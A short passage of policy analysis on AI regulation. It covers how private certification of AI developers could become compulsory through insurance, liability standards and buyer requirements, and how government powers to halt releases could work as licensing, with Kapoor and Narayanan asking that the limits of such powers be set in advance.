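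Ball's certificates could become compulsory in practice without any change in the law. He recalls that in the 1980s, fear of unpredictable lawsuits left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. Insurers with similar fears about AI might cover only certified developers. Courts might treat the certifiers' standards as ordinary care, so a developer without a certificate would look careless. Hospitals and banks might refuse to buy from uncertified developers. A private body could then keep a company out of most of the market by withholding its certificate. Ball's certificate, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, would cover the whole company, so losing it would affect every model the company sold. A developer that gave its models away and carried no insurance would feel much less pressure to get certified.

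A government power to halt releases can also work as a license, unless officials must soon justify each halt in court, as the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require. Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who favors such powers to state in advance what the limits would be, including whether the powers would cover open-weight models, every new release or the movement of researchers between countries. Otherwise, they expect governments to demand more control each time models improve.
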